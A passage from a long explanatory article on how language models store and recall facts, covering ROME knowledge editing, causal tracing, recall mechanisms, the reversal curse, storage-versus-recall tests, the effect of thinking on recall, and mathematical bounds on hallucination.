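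3. It changes W so that the key produces the new value:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text, and the formula uses it to disturb the layer's other associations as little as possible. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* cancels the denominator and leaves Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*) = v\*, so the edited layer maps k\* to v\*, as intended.

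Meng and colleagues tried this on 7,500 false statements in GPT-2 XL and compared it with other methods. The first two columns of figures give the percentage of prompts for which the new, false answer became more probable than the true one. The last column gives the percentage of prompts about similar subjects for which the true answer remained more probable, as it should.

| Method | Original wording | New wording | Similar subjects |
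|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Editing knowledge neurons barely worked. Fine-tuning inserted the new answer but also spread it to subjects that should have kept their old one. ROME mostly avoided both problems. An edit counts as a success if the new answer is more probable than the old one, even if "Paris" is at only 2% and "Seattle" at 1%. Most ROME edits far exceeded this low threshold, with the new answer ahead by an average of 97.9 percentage points in the original wording and 62.7 points in new wordings.

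In one test, the researchers edited the model to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. The edited model then wrote that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine. The edit affected more than the sentence used to make it, but the model also added a false detail that nobody had inserted.

ROME edits also work in only one direction. Editing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" doesn't change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", which requires a separate edit. This fits the example of a model that can name the club that hosted Oasis's first gig but can't name the band when asked about the club.

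Edits also do not reliably carry over to facts that follow from them. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris should also place it in France and say that visitors pay in euros. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) tested prominent editing methods on such implications and found that they often failed to make the related changes. An edited model can therefore give the new answer to a direct question and then contradict it when asked a related one.

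### Where an edit works and where a fact is stored

ROME's success seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found where GPT models store facts. Hase and colleagues checked whether the two methods agreed for individual facts rather than on average. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at several layers, then tried a ROME edit at the same layers.

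Editing methods usually change GPT-J somewhere in layers 4 to 9, but tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Edits worked despite this mismatch. At layer 6, ROME achieved on average 99% of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability, and over 96% at every other layer tested except the last.

At layer 6, edits worked slightly less well for facts with a stronger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was near zero. Across all edits, the choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. ROME succeeded so often that it left little variation between facts for the tracing results to explain, but Hase and colleagues found the same lack of connection between tracing and editing success with other editing methods, measures and models.

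One possible explanation is that every layer adds to the same vector, so a strong enough change in one layer can outweigh what the others contribute. An edit in layer 6 could then override a fact that the model normally retrieves in layer 17. A successful edit proves that a layer can control the answer, but not that the layer held the original fact. This objection doesn't undermine the evidence from tracing, which doesn't depend on editing, but it means that successful edits no longer independently confirm that evidence.

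### Three steps from subject to answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how information reaches the last token of a prompt, where the model predicts the answer. Only attention can move information between tokens, so they stopped the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens, over a few neighbouring layers at a time. For each of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, they tested about 1,200 prompts that the model had completed correctly.

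Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens cut it by 35% to 45%, and this had its greatest effect in earlier layers. Together with further tests, these results suggested a three-step process, which the prompt "Beats Music is owned by ..." can illustrate:

1. Enrichment: early feed-forward layers add many associations to the vector for the last token of "Beats Music".
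2. Passing on the relation: attention carries information about "is owned by" to the last token of the prompt.
3. Extraction: attention in the upper layers uses the relation to pick "Apple" from the associations with Beats Music.

The researchers observed enrichment by converting the subject's vector into a list of words, as if the model were about to predict the next token from it. For "Iron Man", the list included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, almost half of the top 50 tokens for a typical subject also appeared in Wikipedia passages about it. Switching off ten consecutive early feed-forward layers in GPT-2 XL cut this share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%. But the associations were loose. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the list included "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

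The evidence for extraction came from what attention added to the last token. For 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, the model's eventual answer was the top word in at least one attention layer's contribution. Just before extraction, that answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the words in the subject's vector, so attention had selected it from many candidates rather than copying the strongest one.

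Attention layers, like feed-forward layers, seem to store some facts in their weights. In 30% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39% of those in GPT-J, the researchers found an attention head (one of several units that work in parallel in an attention layer) whose weights directly linked the subject to the answer.

This account helps explain why some of Allen-Zhu and Li's models could recite biographies but not answer questions about them. In those models, processing a person's name didn't make the employer available, so there would have been little for attention to extract after enrichment.

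These steps partly overlap. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found that some information about the subject had already spread to the tokens that express the relation, so attention can pick up clues to the answer from both the subject and the relation tokens. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) goes further, as its title indicates. If several parts of a network can supply the same fact, switching off one of them may have little effect even though it normally contributes.

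### Signals for familiar names

These experiments trace correct answers, but other researchers have looked inside models for what determines whether they answer at all. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to break a model's vectors into simpler components, often called features. They found some features that were active when the model had facts about a person or film, and others that were active when it didn't.

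*Do I Know This Entity?* reports that artificially strengthening these features could make a model refuse questions about familiar subjects or invent details about unfamiliar ones. The researchers found the features in a base model, but they also influenced refusals in the chat version, so fine-tuning had apparently made use of a signal already present after pre-training. The features also disrupted the attention heads that normally carry a subject's attributes to the last token, which connects the features to the extraction step.

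Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They built an approximate copy of the model with 30 million features in place of its neurons, traced which features activated which others, and tested the results by changing the original model's activity.

When a user asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it couldn't find a record of such a person. When it was continuing the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it produced "Pickleball". In the chat format, a group of "can't answer" features seemed to be active by default. When the question was about Michael Jordan, "known answer" and "known entity" features suppressed them, and the model answered "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the "known" features for Batkin, the model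 named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

The same mechanism can cause errors even when researchers don't intervene. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. Several of the "known" features were active, though less strongly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-authored the study.

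The signal therefore seems to respond to a familiar name even when the model lacks the requested fact. The model would then be especially likely to invent obscure details about well-known subjects, such as the founding year of a famous institution.

Lindsey and colleagues caution that they found only part of the mechanism. They often had to change the features far more than the features vary naturally, and activating the "unknown name" features didn't make the model refuse the question about Jordan. They trace the Karpathy error in detail, but one error can't show how often hallucinations arise this way.

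### What interventions add to question tests

Asking a model a question can show that it gives the right answer, but not which of many possible calculations it used. Intervening inside the network can show this. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The model had therefore combined two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, rather than only recalling a memorised phrase. The researchers also found signs of a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

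Interventions don't automatically distinguish recalled facts from patterns that happen to give the right answer. Saynova and colleagues checked 1,209 facts for shortcuts. These appear to be the same facts that Geva and colleagues used with GPT-2 XL in 2023. If a shortcut explains 510 of them, some of the supposed recall in the 2023 study may have been guesswork based on names.

The evidence also covers few facts and few models. The main tracing studies used between 652 and about 1,200 statements per model, nearly all in GPT-2 XL (2019) and GPT-J (2021), which are tiny by current standards. The work on Claude 3.5 Haiku studies a much more capable model, but its examples were selected from the cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

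Two leading teams have since scaled back the aim of explaining whole networks. Google DeepMind's team described a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The reasons included a growing need to investigate unwanted behaviour in current models, and concern that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models become more capable.

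Others are more hopeful. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) suggests that researchers may gain little by replacing a network's own neurons with the features of a second network. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, 2026) found that neurons in feed-forward layers have concise descriptions and predictable activity. Their colleague Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, but presents this as a working hypothesis. Even with a good description of every neuron, researchers would need to work out how hundreds of them combine to produce "Seattle".

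## Asking for the same fact in different ways

Tracing a fact inside a network requires access to its weights, which most developers of commercial models keep private. A simpler experiment, which works on any chatbot, is to ask for the same fact in several ways and compare the answers. If a model answers one version of a question correctly and fails another, it has either guessed right once or stored a fact that it can't always recall.

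### Changes of wording

The LAMA test had only one sentence template for each relation. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) collected 328 templates for 38 relations, an average of almost nine per relation. For example, "*Homeland* premiered on ..." and "*Homeland* originally aired on ..." should both produce "Showtime". The researchers also made the task easier than LAMA by limiting the model to answers of the right kind, such as television networks.

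Given two templates with the same meaning, the larger version of BERT gave the same answer, right or wrong, 61.1% of the time. It got 48.1% of the facts right with LAMA's original templates. That rose to 65.7% when a correct answer to any one template was enough, and fell to 29.5% when it had to answer every template correctly. Always giving the most common answer for each relation would have scored 23.1% by that last measure.

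### The reversal curse

Reversing a question can cause a much larger drop. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". Thirty of the facts put the description first, and another thirty put the name first. The training text stated each fact in 30 wordings but never changed the order.

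The largest GPT-3 produced the right name for 96.7% of the description-first facts when given the description, but the right description for 0.1% of them when given the name. For the name-first facts, it scored 50.0% in the trained order and 0% in reverse. In reverse, the correct name was no more probable than a random name from the dataset, so the model showed no sign of partial learning. Versions of GPT-3 from 350 million to 175 billion parameters failed in the same way. Adding other facts in both orders, as examples of reversal, did not help.

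Next-word prediction may explain why models learn a fact in only one direction. A sentence that ends in "Uriah Hawthorne" teaches the model to get from the composition to the composer, but the loss doesn't reward learning the opposite link. This explanation fits ROME's edits, which change a fact in one direction only, and experiments with other kinds of training. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill gaps in text, scored about 80% on a reversal task on which Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks than ordinary ones trained with the same amount of computing.

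The failure concerns facts in the weights rather than logic, since GPT-4 easily infers that B is A when the prompt itself contains "A is B".

Berglund and colleagues also looked for the effect in real facts. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named 79% of them, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they asked it up to ten times for each parent's child, it named the celebrity at least once for only 33% of the pairs. For example, GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him when asked who her son is.

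This second experiment is weaker evidence. The researchers kept only the pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent, so the test favored that direction. They also didn't know what text GPT-4 was trained on. OpenAI might have trained it to withhold information about private individuals, although Llama base models, which had no such training, showed the same asymmetry.

### Separating storage from recall

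To measure encoding and recall separately, Calderon and colleagues built a test called WikiProfile. It contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, each with ten questions. One fact comes from the article on Love and Money, a Scottish band. The article's opening lists three founding members and adds that they formed the band "along with bassist" Bobby Paterson. The questions fall into three groups:

- Two encoding tasks give the model the article's text up to the missing name. In one, the model continues the sentence. In the other, it answers a question about the missing name.
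- Four knowledge questions omit that text. Two are direct (who was the bassist?) and two are reverse (which band did Bobby Paterson form with three former members of Friends Again?). Each comes in a formal and a conversational wording.
- Four multiple-choice questions repeat the knowledge questions with four possible answers.

Each of 13 models answered every question eight times with thinking and eight times without. A model's grade on a question is c/(c + i), where c is the number of correct answers and i is the number of incorrect ones. Calderon and colleagues define a model as encoding a fact if its grade without thinking exceeds 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding tasks, and as knowing the fact if its grade exceeds 0.5 on all four knowledge questions. They count only answers without thinking as evidence of encoding because a model might use thinking to work out an answer that it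 had not stored.

These definitions sort facts into five profiles. In an encoding failure, the model neither encodes nor knows the fact. In a recall failure, it encodes the fact but doesn't know it even with thinking. In direct recall, it encodes the fact and knows it without thinking. In recall with thinking, it encodes the fact but needs thinking to answer all four questions. The rarest profile, inference without encoding, covers facts that the model doesn't encode but can answer with thinking. For example, it might connect Oasis to the Boardwalk by reasoning that the band formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played.

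The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for eight of the models.

| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
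| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 | 35.3 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 56.7 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 | 0.5 |

The Gemini 3 models and GPT-5 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% of all the facts directly, and 11% to 12% even with thinking. By this measure, most errors by the strongest models were failures of recall.

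Larger Gemma models were better at both storing facts and recalling them. From the 1B model to the 27B model, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23%. Dividing the table's direct recall figures by the share of facts encoded shows that the 1B model directly recalled 6% of the facts it encoded, the 4B model 24%, the 12B model 37% and the 27B model 47%. Recall failures rose from 13% to about 32%, and Calderon and colleagues conclude that scale increases what a model stores but doesn't necessarily improve its access to it. However, recall failures can rise simply because there are more encoded facts to fail on.

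Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and graded the answers, which might have favoured Google's models. GPT-5 also graded a sample of 4,160 answers and agreed with Gemini on 98.2% of them.

### Rare facts and reverse questions

Recall failures were more common for obscure subjects. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. In the weaker Gemma models, rare facts were also much less likely than popular ones to be encoded. Earlier studies, such as Kandpal and colleagues', had found that models often get rare facts wrong but hadn't tested whether the weights held them.

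Reverse questions were harder too, but by much less than in Berglund and colleagues' experiments. GPT-5 answered both direct questions correctly for 82.9% of the facts it encoded, and both reverse questions for 74%. Real training text often states a fact in both orders, and Berglund and colleagues had deliberately prevented that.

In the multiple-choice version, reverse questions were no longer harder than direct ones. They were easier for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues infer that models store the link in both directions and that the difficulty lies in producing the answer.

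Another explanation is that once "Love and Money" appears among the options, the model no longer has to recall the band from Bobby Paterson's name. It can recall the band's bassist, which is the direction in the Wikipedia article, and check whether the names match. The multiple-choice results are therefore good evidence that the weights hold the fact, but they don't show that the weights link the bassist to the band.

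Wording mattered much less. Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between formal and conversational versions of the questions in 104 statistical tests. Modern models are probably less sensitive to wording than BERT was, but Elazar and colleagues checked whether individual answers changed, while Calderon and colleagues compared overall success rates. A model could get different facts right in each wording and still have the same success rate.

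### Why thinking helps

Models trained to think before they answer recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they encoded but couldn't recall without thinking, even though recalling a fact such as a bassist's name takes no step-by-step reasoning. Thinking helped most where recall without it was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it added 20 points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones. For GPT-5, it added 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which nearly closed the gap between them. The net benefit is somewhat smaller than the recovery rates suggest, because thinking also caused models to miss some facts that they had answered correctly without it.

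Calderon and colleagues favour the explanation that thinking helps a model reach a fact it has already stored. They also considered two others. Thinking might make the answers more varied, giving the model more chances to hit the right one. But it would then be right less consistently, and the models trained to think became more consistent. (Three of the Gemma models, which were only prompted to reason step by step and not trained to think, became less consistent.) Thinking might instead let a model infer the answer from other facts. It could then help even with facts that the model hadn't encoded, but it recovered at most 20% of those. This evidence isn't decisive, since a model that has stored nothing about a band's bassist may also lack the related facts it would need for an inference.

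In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated how this might work. They used three models in which thinking can be switched on and off, and collected 100 answers to each question in each mode. With thinking on, all three models were more likely to produce a correct answer at least once, and the advantage often grew with the number of attempts. Thinking therefore did more than make an already likely answer the most likely one. Multi-step questions didn't benefit more than simple ones, though the test set contained too few multi-step questions for a precise comparison.

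The researchers then replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single attempt still rose, from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, a corrected selection of SimpleQA questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on a set of questions about authors, spouses, manufacturers and record labels. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the extra length mattered. Each added token gives the network another pass through its layers, and some of that computation apparently helps the model find the answer. Beyond about 2,000 tokens, more filler made the SimpleQA results worse.

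With real thinking, the scores were 27.9% and 56.9% on slightly reduced versions of the two question sets. Filler text gave most of the benefit on a single attempt, but real thinking had a clearer advantage over many attempts, so its content must also matter.

To test whether the content of the thinking mattered, the researchers extracted the facts the model had stated while thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave it the remaining list with thinking switched off. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model had answered "Jitari Malla" without thinking. Given its own list of the first nine kings, it correctly named Birendra. Across both question sets, such lists helped more than filler of the same length. Gekhman and colleagues call this effect factual priming, in which stating related facts makes the right one easier to recall. Such lists can still contain hints, but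 they also helped more than filler when the researchers removed every fact that mentioned the answer.

The related facts come from the same weights as the answer, so they can be false too. The researchers checked them with a version of Gemini that could search the web. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of answers were correct when all the checked facts were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions could produce both kinds of error, but a smaller difference remained between attempts at the same question. This doesn't prove that a false fact causes a wrong answer, because the researchers didn't insert false facts to test their effect, and something else in an attempt may cause both the false fact and the wrong answer.

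Keeping only the attempts whose stated facts were all true would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on the other set. But the selection relied on web searches, so a model couldn't achieve the same improvement from its weights alone. Training may be another way to improve accuracy. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that models trained to reason don't produce their best reasoning on factual questions by default, and that reinforcement learning on such questions can improve it.

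### A smaller average gain

Thinking helped less on the obscure questions in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. Li compared 30 pairs of models with and without thinking. Thinking raised the score in 18 pairs, and the average gain across all 30 was 2.3 percentage points. The changes ranged from a loss of 11.0 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a gain of 17.3 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Li attributes most of the losses to models refusing more questions when they think.

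Differences in scoring explain part of the contrast with WikiProfile. WikiProfile counts a fact as known only if the model answers all four questions correctly, so thinking can turn a fact from unknown to known by fixing a single answer. GPT-5 gained 12 points on direct questions alone, but recall with thinking accounts for 21.5% of all its facts. Li asked one direct question per fact and included many facts that the models had probably never stored. The benefit of thinking disappeared in Li's hardest tier. Thinking therefore helps many models recall facts, but WikiProfile's recovery rates are a poor guide to how much it will improve accuracy on other questions.

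### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

Some stored facts may not surface however often someone asks. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for them in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each of about 1,700 questions, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if the model had not produced it. They then scored every answer in several ways and calculated

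K = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs)

Some scores used only the model's outputs, such as the probability of generating an answer, or of replying "True" when asked whether that answer was correct. Another came from a probe, a simple classifier that takes as input the numbers inside the network while the model processes a question and a proposed answer. The researchers trained the probe on separate questions so that it couldn't learn the test answers during training.

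One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a much higher probability than "Volvo" or "Volvo Buses". Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gave eight pairs. The generation probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three pairs, the "True" test in five, and the probe in all eight.

On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best score based on outputs. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. Some of these rankings could be luck, particularly if the model had given only a few different wrong answers. Choosing the answer that the probe ranked highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached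 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

The probe evaluates an answer it is given, as in a multiple-choice question, and this is easier than producing the answer. The result supports the idea that models hold facts they can't recall, but it comes from small models and only four kinds of fact. It also isn't fully independent of the other evidence, because Zorik Gekhman and Eran Ofek co-wrote this study as well as *Thinking to Recall* and the WikiProfile paper.

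### Whether storage or recall is the bottleneck

Calderon and colleagues argue that the strongest models have stored nearly every fact in the researchers' test, so future improvements may depend less on scale than on better recall. Li found that obscure facts still require more parameters. The two tests contain very different facts, so these conclusions may not conflict.

WikiProfile draws on the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, which developers almost certainly include in their training text. Calderon and colleagues looked for facts that models were likely to have encoded, so that they could test small models too. Even the "rare" facts in their comparison are about subjects with their own Wikipedia article. Li's harder tiers include computer scientists with only 10 to 50 citations, and tier 7 contains only questions that the landmark models missed. So a model could easily encode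 98% of the facts in WikiProfile and few of those in Li's top tier.

The tests agree where they overlap. On WikiProfile's facts, the smaller Gemma models had many more encoding failures than the larger ones. The strongest models have reached the top of WikiProfile's scale, as earlier models did on older question sets.

Li's scores depend on recall as well as storage. In tier 6, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 16.5% of the questions correctly without thinking and 46.4% with it. Since these questions leave little room for inference, many of the extra answers were probably in the weights already. Across the whole test, thinking raised this model's score by 17.3 points, slightly more than Li's formula predicts for a tenfold increase in parameters. Some facts that seem to require a larger model may therefore require only better recall.

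The definitions in WikiProfile also widen the gap between storage and recall. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but it counts as known only if the model passes all four of another set. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing each of the six tests, independently. It would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts and know 0.9⁴ = 66% of them, a gap of 33 points even though the tests are equally hard. Real results for the same fact are not independent, which would make the gap smaller. But BERT's scores of 65.7% for "any" and 29.5% for "all" show that the choice of criterion can have a large effect on real data, though BERT was tested on more versions of each question.

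Under the full rule, GPT-5 directly recalled about 65% of the facts it encoded and failed to recall 35%. When only the two direct questions count, it recalled 82.9% and missed about 17%. Roughly half of the apparent recall problem therefore comes from also requiring the reverse questions. Whether that requirement is reasonable depends on the use. A researcher who knows the bassist and wants to find the band needs the model to answer the reverse question, but someone who only wants the name of a band's bassist doesn't.

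Calderon and colleagues checked that their conclusions hold when a model has to answer each question correctly more than half the time. That check keeps the "any" and "all" rules, so it doesn't remove this imbalance. WikiProfile allows a fairer comparison because one of its encoding tasks puts the Wikipedia text before the direct question. Comparing that task with the same question alone would isolate the effect of the missing text.

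Even after the correction, recall remains the larger problem for GPT-5 on these facts. About 16% of all the facts in the test were ones it had encoded but got wrong on at least one direct question, while about 5% were ones it hadn't encoded. For well-documented facts, better recall could therefore prevent more of a leading model's errors than encoding more facts would. A fact about a scientist with a dozen citations may not be in the weights at all, in which case neither thinking nor rewording the question can recover it.

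## Mathematical arguments about why errors remain

A model that lacks a fact could decline to answer, so missing facts alone don't explain why models make things up. Since 2023, researchers have tried to prove when a language model must produce falsehoods. The most useful proofs concern arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which follow no pattern. In spelling and arithmetic, by contrast, a model can learn the rules from some examples and apply them to others.

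### Counting birthdays

Suppose a training collection contains ten statements of birthdays. Four give Albert Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and a dentist, a baker and a bus driver each appear once. How likely is the next statement from the same sources to be about someone new?

The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, answers this with a simple count. Take one of the ten statements away at random and treat it as the new arrival. If it is about Einstein or Curie, the other nine already include that birthday. If it is about the dentist, the baker or the bus driver, they don't. That happens in three cases out of ten, so the estimate is 30%. In general,

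seen-once rate = (facts stated exactly once) / (all statements)

The seen-once rate is the number of people who appear only once divided by the number of statements. Three of the five people appear only once in the ten statements, so the rate is 30%, not 60%. An estimate from ten statements is very rough, and its error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of statements.

The number of people who appear only once in the text indicates how many others it leaves out. A model might still learn the dentist's birthday from a single mention, so this rate is not the share of facts that a model will get wrong because they appear only once.

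### From missing facts to false statements

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a pre-trained model should generate false statements of this kind at close to the seen-once rate. With the ten birthdays, the argument runs as follows:

1. About 30% of new birthday statements from the same sources would concern people who are missing from the training text.
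2. A model that imitates the text well will also devote about 30% of its birthday statements to people it has no information about.
3. For each of them it can only guess among 365 dates, of which 364 are wrong.
4. About 0.30 × 364/365, or 29.9%, of its birthday statements will therefore be false.

Step 2 depends on the model being calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense, which means that the statements it generates with a given probability have that same probability, on average, in real text. Pre-training pushes a model towards this because, if the model gives a group of statements too little probability overall, raising that probability lowers the loss.

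Calibration usually means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. An assistant that says "I don't know" about every obscure birthday could be perfectly calibrated in this sense, but it is badly calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense because people seldom write "I don't know" in ordinary text.

The theorem states that, for at least 99% of possible training sets,

rate of false statements ≥ seen-once rate − miscalibration − small terms

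The small terms shrink when false statements greatly outnumber true ones and when the training set is large. Kalai and Vempala assume that the training text contains no errors, that each document states at most one fact, and that the text gives no clue about which unseen statements are true. Their model generates text without being asked questions.

They also showed that nobody can prove a much higher bound in general, by constructing a calibrated model whose error rate is no more than the seen-once rate. The model repeats facts from the training text part of the time and otherwise picks unseen statements at random. It would be useless as a chatbot, but the proof only requires that such a model exist.

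The bound doesn't account for every kind of hallucination. Kalai and Vempala's example of an arbitrary fact is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday, and they imagine that half of such details might appear only once in the training data. Titles of books and articles usually appear in many places, so the theorem does little to explain why models invent references. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause. That would fit the tests of scholarly references, in which larger models did much better.

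### Generating an answer and judging one

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that are asked questions and can reply "I don't know". Their proof connects generating statements to the simpler task of judging whether they are correct.

Imagine a quiz in which half the statements are valid ones from real text and half are random errors. Any language model can take this quiz if we count it as accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

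error rate ≥ 2 × (share of the quiz it gets wrong) − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements. δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and how often those statements occur in real text.

Kalai and colleagues give the example of training data in which 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 20% of the valid statements in the quiz will then be about people who don't appear in the training data. The model spreads its probability thinly over their possible birthdays, so it rejects the true dates along with the false ones. Valid statements make up half of the quiz, so the model gets 10% of the quiz wrong this way, and doubling that gives 20%. Subtracting |V|/|E| lowers this by only about 0.3 percentage points, because each birthday has 364 wrong dates for every right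 one.

Some models make no errors, and the formula must hold for them too. In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) check a model that always says "I don't know". It rejects nearly every true statement and so fails about half of the quiz, which alone would imply an error rate near 100%. But its δ is also close to 1, which lowers the bound to about zero.

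A model that only repeats its training text also avoids errors. In the birthday example, it gets 10% of the quiz wrong. It puts all of its probability on statements that make up 80% of real text, so δ is 0.2 and the bound is again zero. Both models avoid errors by departing from the frequencies in real text, which pre-training discourages.

For arbitrary facts, the full theorem states that with at least 99% probability,

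error rate ≥ seen-once rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question, 364 for a birthday, and N is the number of training examples. With a seen-once rate of 20% and a billion examples, the two middle terms each subtract about half a percentage point, so a perfectly calibrated model must err at least 18.9% of the time. With a million examples this lower bound falls to 7.7%, and with 10,000 the formula gives no positive bound. The bound is therefore close to 20% only for very large training sets. The theorem also assumes that users ask about each person as often as that person appears in the training text. Users who ask about more obscure people should expect more errors.

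The link to judging also covers errors not caused by missing facts. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from only the previous two. It therefore makes the same prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of" as after the same sentence with "He", because both end in "out of". The correct continuations are "her mind" and "his mind", so across the two sentences the model must be wrong at least half the time. A design that uses more of the sentence would help, but more training text wouldn't.

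### What scaling can change

The number of parameters doesn't appear in the bound. A larger model can store more of the facts in its training text, which lowers its error rate towards the bound. The error rate can't fall below the bound while the model remains calibrated.

More text can lower the bound, though it also brings in new facts that appear only once. Suppose we add ten more birthday statements: four about Einstein, three about Curie, one about the dentist and one each about two people not mentioned before. The dentist leaves the seen-once group and the two new people join it, so the group grows from three people to four. But there are now 20 statements, so the seen-once rate falls from 30% to 20%.

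The bound may fall much more slowly as real collections grow. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, a constant share of the distinct items appears exactly once however large the collection gets. The bound still falls in such data because the seen-once rate divides by the number of statements, not the number of distinct facts. In the birthday example, the share of people who appear once falls only from 60% to 57%, while the seen-once rate falls by a third.

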